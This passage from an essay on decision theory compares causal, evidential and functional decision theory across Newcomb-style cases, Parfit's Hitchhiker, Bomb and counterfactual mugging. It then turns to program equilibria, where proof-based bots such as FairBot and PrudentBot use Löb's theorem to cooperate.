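| **Row plays bottom** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

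Right is Column's dominant move, because it gives her 4 instead of 3 if Row plays top and 2 instead of 1 if he plays bottom. Row has no dominant move, because he does better with top if she plays left and with bottom if she plays right. Since he expects her to play right, he plays bottom, and they get 2 each. If Column could commit to left, Row would play top, and both would do better, with 4 for him and 3 for her. If committing reduces her payoff by 0.2, she gets 2.8, still well above 2.

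A resolute Column would skip the fee, resolve to play left and hope to get the full 3. But Row may have no way to verify her resolution. Suppose he thinks she will play left with probability *q*. Top is then worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* to him, and bottom is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*, so he plays top only if *q* is more than a half. If he thinks there is a 40% chance that she will keep her resolution, he plays bottom. If she then plays left, she gets 1, the worst payoff she could have had. Paying 0.2 for a contract that this Row can read would raise her payoff from 1 to 2.8.

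The game is not time-invariant when Row can check contracts but not resolutions. Row responds differently to a Column who signs a contract than to one who decides when she plays, even though both play left. Column pays for the contract because Row can't observe her resolution, so the payment isn't evidence about whether her reasoning is faulty. If Row could read her decision procedure as easily as he reads a contract, she would get 3 for playing left without paying anyone. The game would then be time-invariant, though its payoffs would be the same, and paying for a contract would be as wasteful as the fee the CDT agent pays in Newcomb's problem.

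A payoff table alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the time of deciding matters. That also depends on what the counterparty can detect and whether he looks for anything besides the move.

### Rewarding a choice or a way of choosing

A counterparty might base a reward on when an agent made her decision, or on whether she used a particular theory, consulted an astrologer or tossed a coin. The outcome of a decision-determined problem depends on which choices the agent makes, not on how she reaches them. Such a problem is a fair test of decision theories in the sense that an agent can win with any theory that recommends the winning choice. It is also time-invariant, because the time at which she decides is part of how she reaches her choice.

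Yudkowsky separates decision-determined problems from action-determined problems, in which only the act itself matters. Newcomb's problem is usually decision-determined without being action-determined. Suppose an agent decides to take only the opaque box, and the predictor foresees this, but the agent stumbles and carries off both. She leaves with $1,001,000. Someone who decided to take both boxes would perform the same act and leave with $1,000. A CDT agent does well when only her act matters, because she compares the consequences of her acts. She can do badly when a counterparty responds to her decision other than through her act.

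Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem is not quite decision-determined, because his predictor leaves the opaque box empty if she foresees that the agent will choose by a random event, such as a coin toss. If two people each take only the opaque box, one after thinking it over and the other because her coin came up heads, the first gets the million and the second gets nothing. People who toss a fair coin average $500, since they take the visible $1,000 half the time and otherwise get nothing. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on an explanatory website, mentions the clause about random choice as part of the original specification but states the problem without it.

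The predictor could instead avoid penalising coin-tossers for their method by filling the box with a probability equal to the agent's own probability *p* of taking it alone. The agent would then expect $1,000,000*p* + $1,000(1 − *p*), or $500,500 for a fair coin. She would still do best by being certain to take one box, but the predictor would respond only to how likely she is to make each choice. Leslie's predictor needs no such rule, because she predicts his near-random choices correctly anyway.

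Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box is much further from being decision-determined. The counterparty rewards only agents who choose by the alphabetical order of their options. Someone who compares the payoffs and picks the same option gets nothing. An agent who foresaw this might pay to have her decision procedure replaced with an alphabetical one, and she would be right to. But that would not show that people should generally choose alphabetically, because for any decision theory, however good, one can invent a counterparty who rewards people for not using it.

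If a counterparty pays only people who decided before noon, an agent who comes to the right decision at one o'clock goes unpaid because of that rule, though her reasoning may have been good. This is why Yudkowsky's test applies only to time-invariant problems.

### Whether the same outcome is enough

A causal decision theorist can accept all of these definitions and still reject Yudkowsky's conclusion. She can point out that an agent who binds herself before the prediction causes the million to appear, because the predictor examines her, finds that she is bound to take only the opaque box, and puts the million in it. An agent who chooses after the prediction faces an opaque box that is already full or empty, so leaving the other box only loses her $1,000. If she finds a million dollars, it is there because of what she was like earlier, and she would have received it even if she had taken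 both boxes.

The two agents perform the same act and get the same money, but their decisions have different effects. Someone who judges decisions by their effects therefore has good reason to judge these two differently. On this view, the CDT agent pays to be bound because that is the only way she can cause the million to be there, not because she thinks her later decision will be a mistake. Once that chance has passed, taking one box can no longer cause the million to be there. She would give the same explanation on both days.

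In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment proposes evaluating an option by considering possibilities that match the actual world in every fact the decision does not causally affect. When an agent is standing in front of the boxes, this means holding their contents fixed, but not when she can still bind herself before the prediction, because that decision can affect what is put in them. Following a single standard of this kind therefore leads to different choices at the two times.

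Those who make this objection also explain why one-boxers are richer. Yudkowsky quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, early defenders of CDT, who say that if a good predictor richly rewards irrational behaviour, irrational people will get rich. He also quotes a dialogue by the philosopher James Joyce between Irene, who took one box and has a million dollars, and Rachel, who took both and has a thousand. When Irene asks why she isn't rich, Rachel answers that she never had the chance to take a million, because the predictor had identified her as someone who would take both boxes. She took all the money there was. She can wish she had been the sort of person who finds a full box, and so had Irene's options, without thinking Irene chose well.

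*Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 1988) gives a similar account of Gauthier's case for being disposed to cooperate. The cooperative agent gains because others include her in arrangements from which they would exclude a pure maximiser, so the benefit lies in the opportunities she has to choose rather than in her choices themselves.

William Bamberger, an economist whose letter Nozick discusses in the column, complained that one-boxers compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take both, when an agent needs to know what she herself would get from each choice. Rachel would say that she would get nothing from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both.

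Yudkowsky replies that we make decisions for the sake of their outcomes. In the Alphabetical Box, Rachel would have a good excuse, because no choice she reached by her usual reasoning could have won her the money. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor pays anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reason, and Irene got her million by making a choice that was also open to Rachel. If two agents do the same thing and end up with the same money, Yudkowsky sees no reason for either to care which of them caused it, and caring about this costs Rachel $999,000 without getting her anything she wants.

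This reply depends on the assumption that Rachel cares only about outcomes. Someone who valued having caused her own good fortune could reasonably pay to cause it, just as she might pay more for a cake she had baked herself. Causal decision theorists can usually accept the assumption, since they want the money as much as anyone does. They disagree about what a single agent should compare to get it.

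The reply also assumes that Rachel can infer what she would have won by taking one box from the winnings of people who take it. This kind of inference fails in Newcomb's Soda. The volunteers who choose chocolate are far richer than those who choose vanilla, but a vanilla-eater who envied them would only have lost $1,000 by choosing chocolate. Rachel thinks her own position is exactly like the vanilla-eater's. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) recall the philosopher David Lewis's charge that EDT recommends managing the news instead of improving the facts. They agree with the charge but deny that Newcomb's problem proves it, since FDT also leads agents to take one box there.

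Yudkowsky therefore has to explain why group winnings are a good guide in one problem and a bad one in the other. Nozick thought that anyone who argues from a parallel case must give such an explanation. The two problems do differ in what an agent would have committed herself to beforehand. Before the prediction, committing to one box raises her chance of the million from 1% to 99%. Before the soda, committing to chocolate leaves her chance at 50% and costs her $1,000. An agent who acts as she would have committed herself to act will choose one box and vanilla ice cream. But Rachel already agrees about what she should have committed herself to, and she denies that this determines what she should do once the boxes are on the table.

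## The argument for acting as one would have committed to act

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it does determine this. They call their reasoning the argument from precommitment. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Before the counterparty responds, it would be rational for the agent to commit herself to a certain act.
2. If she is predictably going to choose that act when the time comes, the counterparty will respond as he would have responded to the commitment.
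3. If it would be rational to commit to an act, and choosing it live earns the same response, then it is rational to choose it live.
4. So it is rational for her to choose the act when the time comes.

Yudkowsky and Soares state step 3 as the general principle that when precommitting is rational, predictably behaving as if one had precommitted should be rational too. We can call this the transfer premise, because it transfers a verdict of rationality from the commitment to the later choice.

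In support, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the act itself is what matters for practical purposes, and that agents who predictably act as they would have committed to act tend to get rich. Such agents also avoid the trouble and expense of arranging a commitment in advance. Rachel, who took both boxes, accepts steps 1 and 2 in Newcomb's problem but rejects the transfer premise.

### Parfit's Hitchhiker

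The argument is easiest to accept in a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ann is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert would cost Ann the equivalent of $1,000,000.

Once Ann is safely in the city, a causal decision theorist would say that she gains nothing by paying. An evidential decision theorist would agree, because Ann already knows that she is safe, and paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. If Ann follows either theory and can foresee in the desert that she won't pay, she can't honestly say that she will, and the driver will probably leave her there.

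| | Driver believes her | Driver doesn't believe her | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann would pay** | 99% chance of losing $1,000 | 1% chance of losing $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| **Ann would not pay** | 1% chance of losing nothing | 99% chance of losing $1,000,000 | $990,000 |

These figures assume that the driver recognises honest promises and lies equally well. If she recognises each with probability *p*, payers lose 1,000*p* + 1,000,000(1 − *p*) on average and non-payers lose 1,000,000*p*, so payers do better whenever *p* is above 50.025%. Payers can also do better when she recognises one more reliably than the other. If she picked up 60% of payers and 50% of non-payers, payers would lose $400,600 on average and non-payers $500,000.

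A non-payer should therefore be willing to spend up to $979,010 on a contract that forces her to pay, if the driver is equally accurate about people who have signed one. That gives us step 1. Step 2 is less secure, because the driver can detect lies but can't see the future. Someone who sincerely expected to pay but then changed her mind at the cash machine would get the lift and keep the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by assuming that agents are smart enough to know what they will do. Without that assumption, the case is closer to Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which the billionaire pays for an intention.

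### Seeing the million

Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave behind the $1,000 in the first. Suppose the agent sees that both are full. CDT recommends taking both, and so does EDT, because her choice no longer gives her any evidence about what the second box contains. According to FDT, she should leave the $1,000.

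Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent who would leave the $1,000 has a 99% chance of finding the million and a 1% chance of finding the second box empty, in which case she takes the $1,000, so her expected payoff is $990,010. An agent who would take both has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, so her expected payoff is $11,000. Adding $1,001,000 to each expected payoff in the Hitchhiker gives the same figures. The driver's lift corresponds to the million in the box, and the fare corresponds to the $1,000 left behind.

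Yet some philosophers think that Ann should pay the driver and that the agent should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people are responding to the framing, because they picture the money sitting in the box in one story and dying in the desert in the other. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

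The moral difference may be more important than they allow. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that we can get agents to cooperate by changing what they care about instead of how they decide. If cheating the driver would bother Ann more than losing $1,000, she should pay according to CDT. Nobody has a similar reason to leave $1,000 in a box. The Hitchhiker tests the argument from precommitment only if Ann doesn't care about the driver or her own honesty, and people who imagine her that way may feel less sure that she should pay.

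An EDT agent takes one box when she can't see the million and both when she can. If the boxes are transparent, she would therefore pay for a blindfold, as long as the predictor knew she would be wearing it. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming, since economists usually assume that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off.

Acting as one would have committed to act sometimes requires no sacrifice. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends it only if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she won't. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying would mean she has no termites. But if the chance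 of termites is *t*, agents who would pay lose 1,000,000*t* + 1,000(1 − *t*) on average, while those who would refuse lose only 1,000,000*t*. Before any letter arrived, even the EDT agent would have committed to refusing. A CDT agent refuses without having to think about commitments.

### Choosing a policy before the evidence

An agent who leaves the $1,000 behind while looking at a full box is following the policy she would have chosen before she looked. A policy specifies what to do after each possible observation, and an agent who keeps to the one she would have judged best beforehand is updateless. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) describes a decision algorithm that works this way. The algorithm has access to its own source code and receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data. For each output it could return for that input, it works out how every program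 its preferences cover would then run, and it picks the output with the best results overall. It does not first use the input to revise its probabilities, as an ordinary Bayesian agent would. Dai leaves open how the algorithm should reason about the logical consequences of its own output.

His first example is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A highly accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. In Dai's version she starts with $100. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent who would refuse ends up with $100 either way. Paying remains the better policy as long as it raises her chance of getting the prize on tails by more than one percentage point.

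An agent who has seen the coin land heads knows that she will get nothing for her $100. Unlike Ann, who owes her life to being a payer, she has gained nothing from being one. An updateless agent pays anyway, but CDT and EDT recommend refusing, even though before the toss both would have recommended committing to pay.

Updateless agents still use what they learn. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who thought he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus until he tasted both and found the opposite. MacAskill worries that judging the choice by the earlier probabilities would favour avocado. Abram Demski, a researcher who defends updateless theories, replies in the comments that the best policy all along was to eat whichever sandwich one turned out to like. Dai's algorithm, predicting draws without replacement from an urn of five red and five white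 balls, gives red a probability of 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn, as a Bayesian would. Updateless and updating agents choose differently in cases like the mugging, where what the agent would do after one observation affects what she gets after another.

How far back the agent imagines committing also matters. Schwarz imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, but who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. According to Schwarz, FDT therefore tells him to have children. But he could never have committed to this in time, because his father decided before he was born. Only an imaginary self from before his birth could have made the commitment, and that self would know almost nothing about the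 life he would have.

### When a commitment would have been useless

In other cases a commitment would have been possible but pointless, so step 1 fails. MacAskill describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. The predictor will be right more often than chance, which is enough to create a Newcomb problem. But signing a contract to take one box would not change an Englishwoman's nationality, so the predictor would still leave the opaque box empty. She has no reason to sign, so the argument from precommitment gives her no reason to take one box.

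MacAskill thinks she should take both boxes under FDT too, since this predictor has no model of her decision procedure. He counts this against the theory, arguing that most ways of predicting people don't involve such a model and that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Someone who relies on the argument from precommitment can reply that the predictor's method matters because it determines whether a commitment would have done any good.

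The argument also gives a CDT agent no reason to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with her psychological twin. If she had bound herself the day before to cooperate, and her twin couldn't see this, she would not cause him to cooperate and would only give up the extra payoff from defecting. An FDT agent cooperates with her twin because the same procedure produces both moves, and this reason does not depend on what either would have committed to.

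### Rational commitments to irrational acts

Parfit held that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally later. In one of his examples, a robber threatens a man's family to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational. If Parfit is right, the transfer premise is false.

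Schwarz says it is standard lore among decision theorists that being irrational can leave a person better off. In his example, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because blackmailers tend not to target people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this advice "insane" because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

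Gibbard, Harper and Joyce, who regard the one-boxer's million as a reward for irrationality, can likewise endorse committing in advance to one-boxing but reject one-boxing at the moment of choice. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Joyce and Simon Burgess, another causal decision theorist, accept the consequence that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the correct theory should recommend its own use, but a CDT agent who could rewrite herself would stop following CDT in future problems of this kind. They add that defenders of every theory would be glad to hear that their daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wanted. It would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children for the children's good.

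MacAskill replies that what a parent should hope for depends on the world and on what the parent knows. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that his daughter followed another theory. If he could see into the boxes and she couldn't, he would hope she took both, whatever was in them. But a parent asked before the prediction would hope she was going to take one. So the example doesn't settle the original question of whether to judge her choice from before the prediction or after it.

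MacAskill suggests applying CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else we might evaluate. Defecting can then be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though the right character to have is a cooperative one, for instance because others can detect it. He dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that a single thing is both, whereas he thinks the disposition is rational and the resulting act is not.

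Schwarz has another reason to reject the transfer premise. On his account, a bound agent takes one box without deciding to, so endorsing the binding doesn't mean endorsing any decision to take one box. However, he and other causal decision theorists must accept that it can be rational to pay today to prevent oneself from making a rational choice tomorrow.

### Bomb

MacAskill presses the objection with a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation showed her taking Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases and left a note saying that the agent would take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices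 again.

Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. Under FDT, she should take Left, because if her decision procedure chose Left, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb there. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one.

The case is troublesome because the first two steps of the argument from precommitment seem to hold. Before the prediction, committing to Left would almost certainly save the agent $100, with a one in a trillion trillion risk of a horrible death. Unless she values avoiding that death at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars, she should make the commitment, and a causal decision theorist would agree. The predictor also treats the agent's live choice just as she would treat a commitment. The transfer premise then implies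 that the agent should burn to death to save $100. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has a reason to reject the premise, even in the Hitchhiker, where its advice is more appealing.

Demski replies that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to face it. We should then judge agents by how they do across every situation that could have arisen, including those without a bomb. By this standard Left is the better policy, and agents who follow it almost never see a bomb. MacAskill doesn't find the standard compelling. It explains why the agent would have wanted to commit to Left, which he never denied, but she is already facing the bomb when she chooses.

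Another reply is that MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If she saw that Left was empty, she would have taken it, so a bomb in the real Left box means that the predictor made a mistake. An updateless agent can then take Left when it is empty and Right when it isn't, and survive. *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as "Commitment Theory"* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, removes the ambiguity with a version called Bomb\*, in which the predictor forecasts what the agent will do on seeing the bomb, and FDT still tells her to take Left. Bomb\* also doesn't mention a simulation, which makes it harder for her to argue that she may be the simulated agent and can still cause the real box to be empty.

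### Newcomb's Revenge

People who would take Left in Bomb at least save $100 nearly every time. Schwarz doubts that one-boxers have even this kind of advantage overall. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, an agent faces the usual two boxes, but the demon who filled them tried to find out what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem. The demon left the opaque box empty if she would take one box there, and put $1,000,000 in it if she would take both. Everyone, including followers of FDT, should take both boxes in this new case. Those who would take both in the original problem then leave with $1,001,000, while those who would take one leave with $1,000.

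A defender of FDT can object that the outcome in Revenge depends on a choice the agent never faces. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does best only in what they call fair problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand, much as it does in a decision-determined problem. Schwarz sees no difference in fairness between a demon that rewards a disposition to take one box and a demon that rewards a disposition to take two. MacAskill adds that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't managed to define the class of fair problems or explain why doing best in it matters.

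But in Newcomb's problem, an agent who decides on one box after hearing the rules finds the million, because the predictor expected her to decide that way. In Revenge, no conclusion she could reach about the boxes in front of her would have filled them. Revenge is therefore not a counterexample to the rule that an agent should act in each problem as she would have committed to act in it.

It does refute the broader claim that one-boxers are bound to do better over a lifetime. If both demons predict perfectly and an agent will meet one of them, a one-boxing disposition has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of Revenge is below 49.975%. An agent who knew that she would face Revenge and never the original would commit to taking two boxes in the original, and would lose nothing by doing so.

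So which disposition does better depends on which kind of problem is more common. Schwarz considers the two equally far-fetched. One of his readers argues that people constantly judge others' character to decide whether to trust them, which resembles Newcomb's problem, whereas demons who punish the trustworthy are rare. Schwarz concedes that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people wanted only things like money or pleasure. But people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other, and that changes the payoffs. The reader seems right that such demons are rarer than Newcomb-like problems, but this supports being trustworthy more clearly than it supports any particular decision theory.

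### Cohesive decision theory and "commitment theory"

Meacham considers cohesive decision theory, which accepts the transfer premise but keeps more of standard decision theory. Under this theory, an agent does what she would have bound herself to do, and either CDT or EDT can determine which commitment would have been best. Eve, for example, would stop eating the apple after some finite number of pieces without needing to bind herself. No number would be best, however, because one more piece would always have been better.

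The table compares what CDT and EDT recommend to an agent at the moment of choice with what they would have recommended the agent commit to before the counterparty made any prediction or move.

| | CDT, live | EDT, live | CDT, in advance | EDT, in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | Two boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| **Transparent version, both full** | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box | One box |
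| **Parfit's Hitchhiker** | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay | Pay |
| **Termite letter** | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Bomb\*** | Right | Right | Left | Left |
| **Dilemma with a twin** | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |

FDT matches the last column in all six cases. It would differ in the smoking case if the lesion was there before the agent could commit, because EDT would then recommend committing to abstain. Moving the decision earlier removes many of the disagreements between CDT and EDT, but not the one about twins. Cohesive decision theory has the same trouble with Bomb\* as FDT, since it makes taking Left the rational choice.

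The 2026 essay tries to avoid calling that choice rational. It proposes that FDT's defenders present their rule as a "commitment theory", which would tell us when to make our future selves choose irrationally, and leave the question of which choices are rational to decision theory. It says everyone should make "the great commitment" to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. At the cash machine, someone who has made this commitment wishes she could keep the $1,000 but can't bring herself to. In Bomb\*, she weeps, reaches for Right, and finally takes Left out of loyalty to her past self. The essay treats it as an empirical question whether a real person could go that far.

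The author considers the great commitment good by definition, but a causal decision theorist should want to add an exception. Committing today can influence only predictions made from now on, so where a prediction already exists, she would do better to stay free. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent who rewrote herself would keep using CDT in any problem already under way. The author answers that nobody has yet predicted real people accurately enough for this to matter. That may be true of the essay's readers, but the predictor in Bomb\* is long dead, and the agent may have made her commitment too late to influence the prediction. The author also compares the commitment to telling oneself at night to get up early. That is a resolution, and Kavka would doubt that anyone can resolve to do what she expects to have no reason to do.

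Wei Dai objected that the proposal gives up the word "rational" too soon. He thinks getting the word's meaning right matters more than making FDT's advice easier to accept. Before conceding that people should force their future selves to be irrational, he wants to rule out the simpler account that they should do what is rational at all times. The essay's author suggested in reply that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. Ann would then be rational in one respect if she paid the driver and in the other if she kept the money, and she would still have to decide which to do.

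## Prisoner's Dilemmas between programs that read each other

The Hitchhiker is hard to judge partly because nobody has specified exactly what Ann is like. She may be sincere, she may change her mind in the city, and the driver has little evidence besides her face. If the players are instead computer programs that can read each other's code before they move, we can work out exactly what each will do and what the other can know about it.

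In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and then either cooperates or defects, with the same payoffs as before. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player gains by submitting a different one.

The simplest programs ignore the code they receive. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. If both players submit DefectBot, they are in a program equilibrium, because no program can get more than 1 against DefectBot. So mutual defection can still be an equilibrium when programs read each other's code, although reading code also makes a better equilibrium possible.

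### Cooperating only with a copy

Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Tennenholtz later used the same idea. If Ann and Ben both submit this program, they get 2 each. If Ben submits any other program, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, although the players meet only once and have no reputations to protect.

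If Ann adds a comment to her code (a note for human readers that the computer skips), the two texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. The same thing happens if Ann writes her program in Python and Ben writes his in C++ (Critch 2016, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*). Ann could give her program a list of other texts to accept, but it would still defect against any cooperative program not on the list.

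A game against a copy-matching program is not decision-determined, because the program checks how the other player's code is written, not what it will do.

### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that does respond to what the other will do. FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so Peano arithmetic can also prove things about programs.

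FairBot easily finds a proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so it cooperates too. To cooperate with DefectBot, it would need a proof that DefectBot cooperates. No such proof exists, because the statement is false and sound axioms don't prove false statements. FairBot therefore defects, and both players get 1.

A more sophisticated program can't exploit FairBot either. It would have to defect while FairBot cooperated, and FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program will cooperate. A program can include a step at which it reconsiders, as Ann might at the cash machine, but a proof that it cooperates covers the whole computation, including that step.

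Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. The result is surprising because it seems that neither program can go first, so both proof searches should fail and both programs should defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen in a version of this case, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

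The notation □P means "there is a proof of P". By Löb's theorem, if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P. In words, if the system can prove that a statement is true if provable, then it can prove the statement itself. This is surprising because anyone who trusts the axioms already believes that whatever can be proved from them is true. But if the system could prove that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, is true if provable, then it could also prove the Riemann hypothesis.

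For the two FairBots, □P → P follows from their code. Let A be the statement that Ann's FairBot cooperates and B the statement that Ben's does.

1. Ann's program cooperates if there is a proof that Ben's does, so □B → A. Likewise, □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. Each program would then find the proof it needs and cooperate. So □(A and B) → (A and B), and the system can prove this by examining the code.
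4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".

Since there is a proof that both cooperate, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates itself. Neither has to risk cooperating without a proof. The argument doesn't assume that the two programs have the same text, so they can differ in their comments or programming language. No program can get 3 from FairBot, so neither player can improve on 2 by submitting a different program, and the pair is therefore a program equilibrium.

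Löb's theorem may still look like a trick. It rests on the fact that a sentence can refer to its own provability. Applied to the FairBots, with P standing for "both cooperate", its proof goes roughly like this:

1. Construct a sentence S equivalent to "if there is a proof of S, then P".
2. Suppose there were a proof of S. The system could check it, and so could also prove that there is a proof of S. Combining this with S itself would give a proof of P.
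3. A proof of P would make both programs cooperate, so P would be true. Hence, if there is a proof of S, then P.
4. But the last sentence of step 3 is S, so S now has a proof. By step 2, P has one too.

One can't use the same argument to show that the FairBots defect. A FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates, and defects only if it fails to find one, so a proof of defection would not make it do anything.

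### PrudentBot and unconditional cooperation

FairBot gets 2 from CooperateBot when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot pass both tests.

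The second test needs slightly stronger axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and finds none. Proving that this search fails requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot runs this test with consistency added as an axiom.

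PrudentBot also has to check how its opponent treats a third program, because CooperateBot and FairBot both provably cooperate with PrudentBot and it can't distinguish them by that alone. Barasz and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of proof-based programs, any program that looks only at how its opponent treats it and provably cooperates with FairBot must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

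The table gives the payoff to the player whose program is on the left.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Copy-matcher | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Copy-matcher** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

CooperateBot cooperates unconditionally, and its commitment is the easiest to verify, but PrudentBot defects against it because it would cooperate regardless. FairBot's cooperation is harder to prove and depends on what the other program does, yet it earns 2 against PrudentBot. A commitment to cooperate gives the counterparty a reason to cooperate only if it would lapse when he defects, which is why Ann's instructions to her referee had to be conditional.

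If PrudentBot seems to treat a trusting partner badly, Barasz and colleagues think that is because we imagine programs as people. They give the deliberately silly example of a man with a cold, who could repay the virus for not making him sicker by going out and infecting his friends. Nobody feels bound to do so, because the virus isn't responding to what he will do. They also quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who held on other grounds that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents".

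PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column of the table, but no program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot scores 2 against it, while FairBot and PrudentBot each score 1. TrollBot penalises a good procedure, much as Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box does. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a naturally occurring TrollBot.

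### Limits on the length of proofs

As described so far, FairBot is not quite a program, because a search through infinitely many possible proofs may never end. Critch limits the search to proofs of at most *k* characters. If FairBot finds no such proof that the other program cooperates, it defects. With a very small *k*, it defects even against CooperateBot, because even the proof that CooperateBot cooperates is longer than *k* characters.

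Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two bounded FairBots cooperate once *k* is large enough, even if their limits differ. The search can be extremely slow if a program tries every string in alphabetical order, but the result doesn't depend on the order, so a designer could have the program try a known proof first. PrudentBot is harder to adapt because it has to prove that another program's search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof will generally fit within the same limit as the search.

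Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare bounded FairBot with CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which defects only if it finds a proof that the other program will defect. CUPOD never exploits another program, while FairBot is never exploited.

Two CUPODs with a large enough *k* both defect, even though CUPOD sounds like the friendlier program. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and each program finds it. In the mirror-image case, two bounded FairBots cooperate, but when Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do, around 95% expected them to defect.

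They left open what happens when bounded FairBot plays CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) answers this for a particular proof system, in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping the two words throughout both programs turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves in this match. FairBot is never exploited, so it can't be the one that cooperates. It defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

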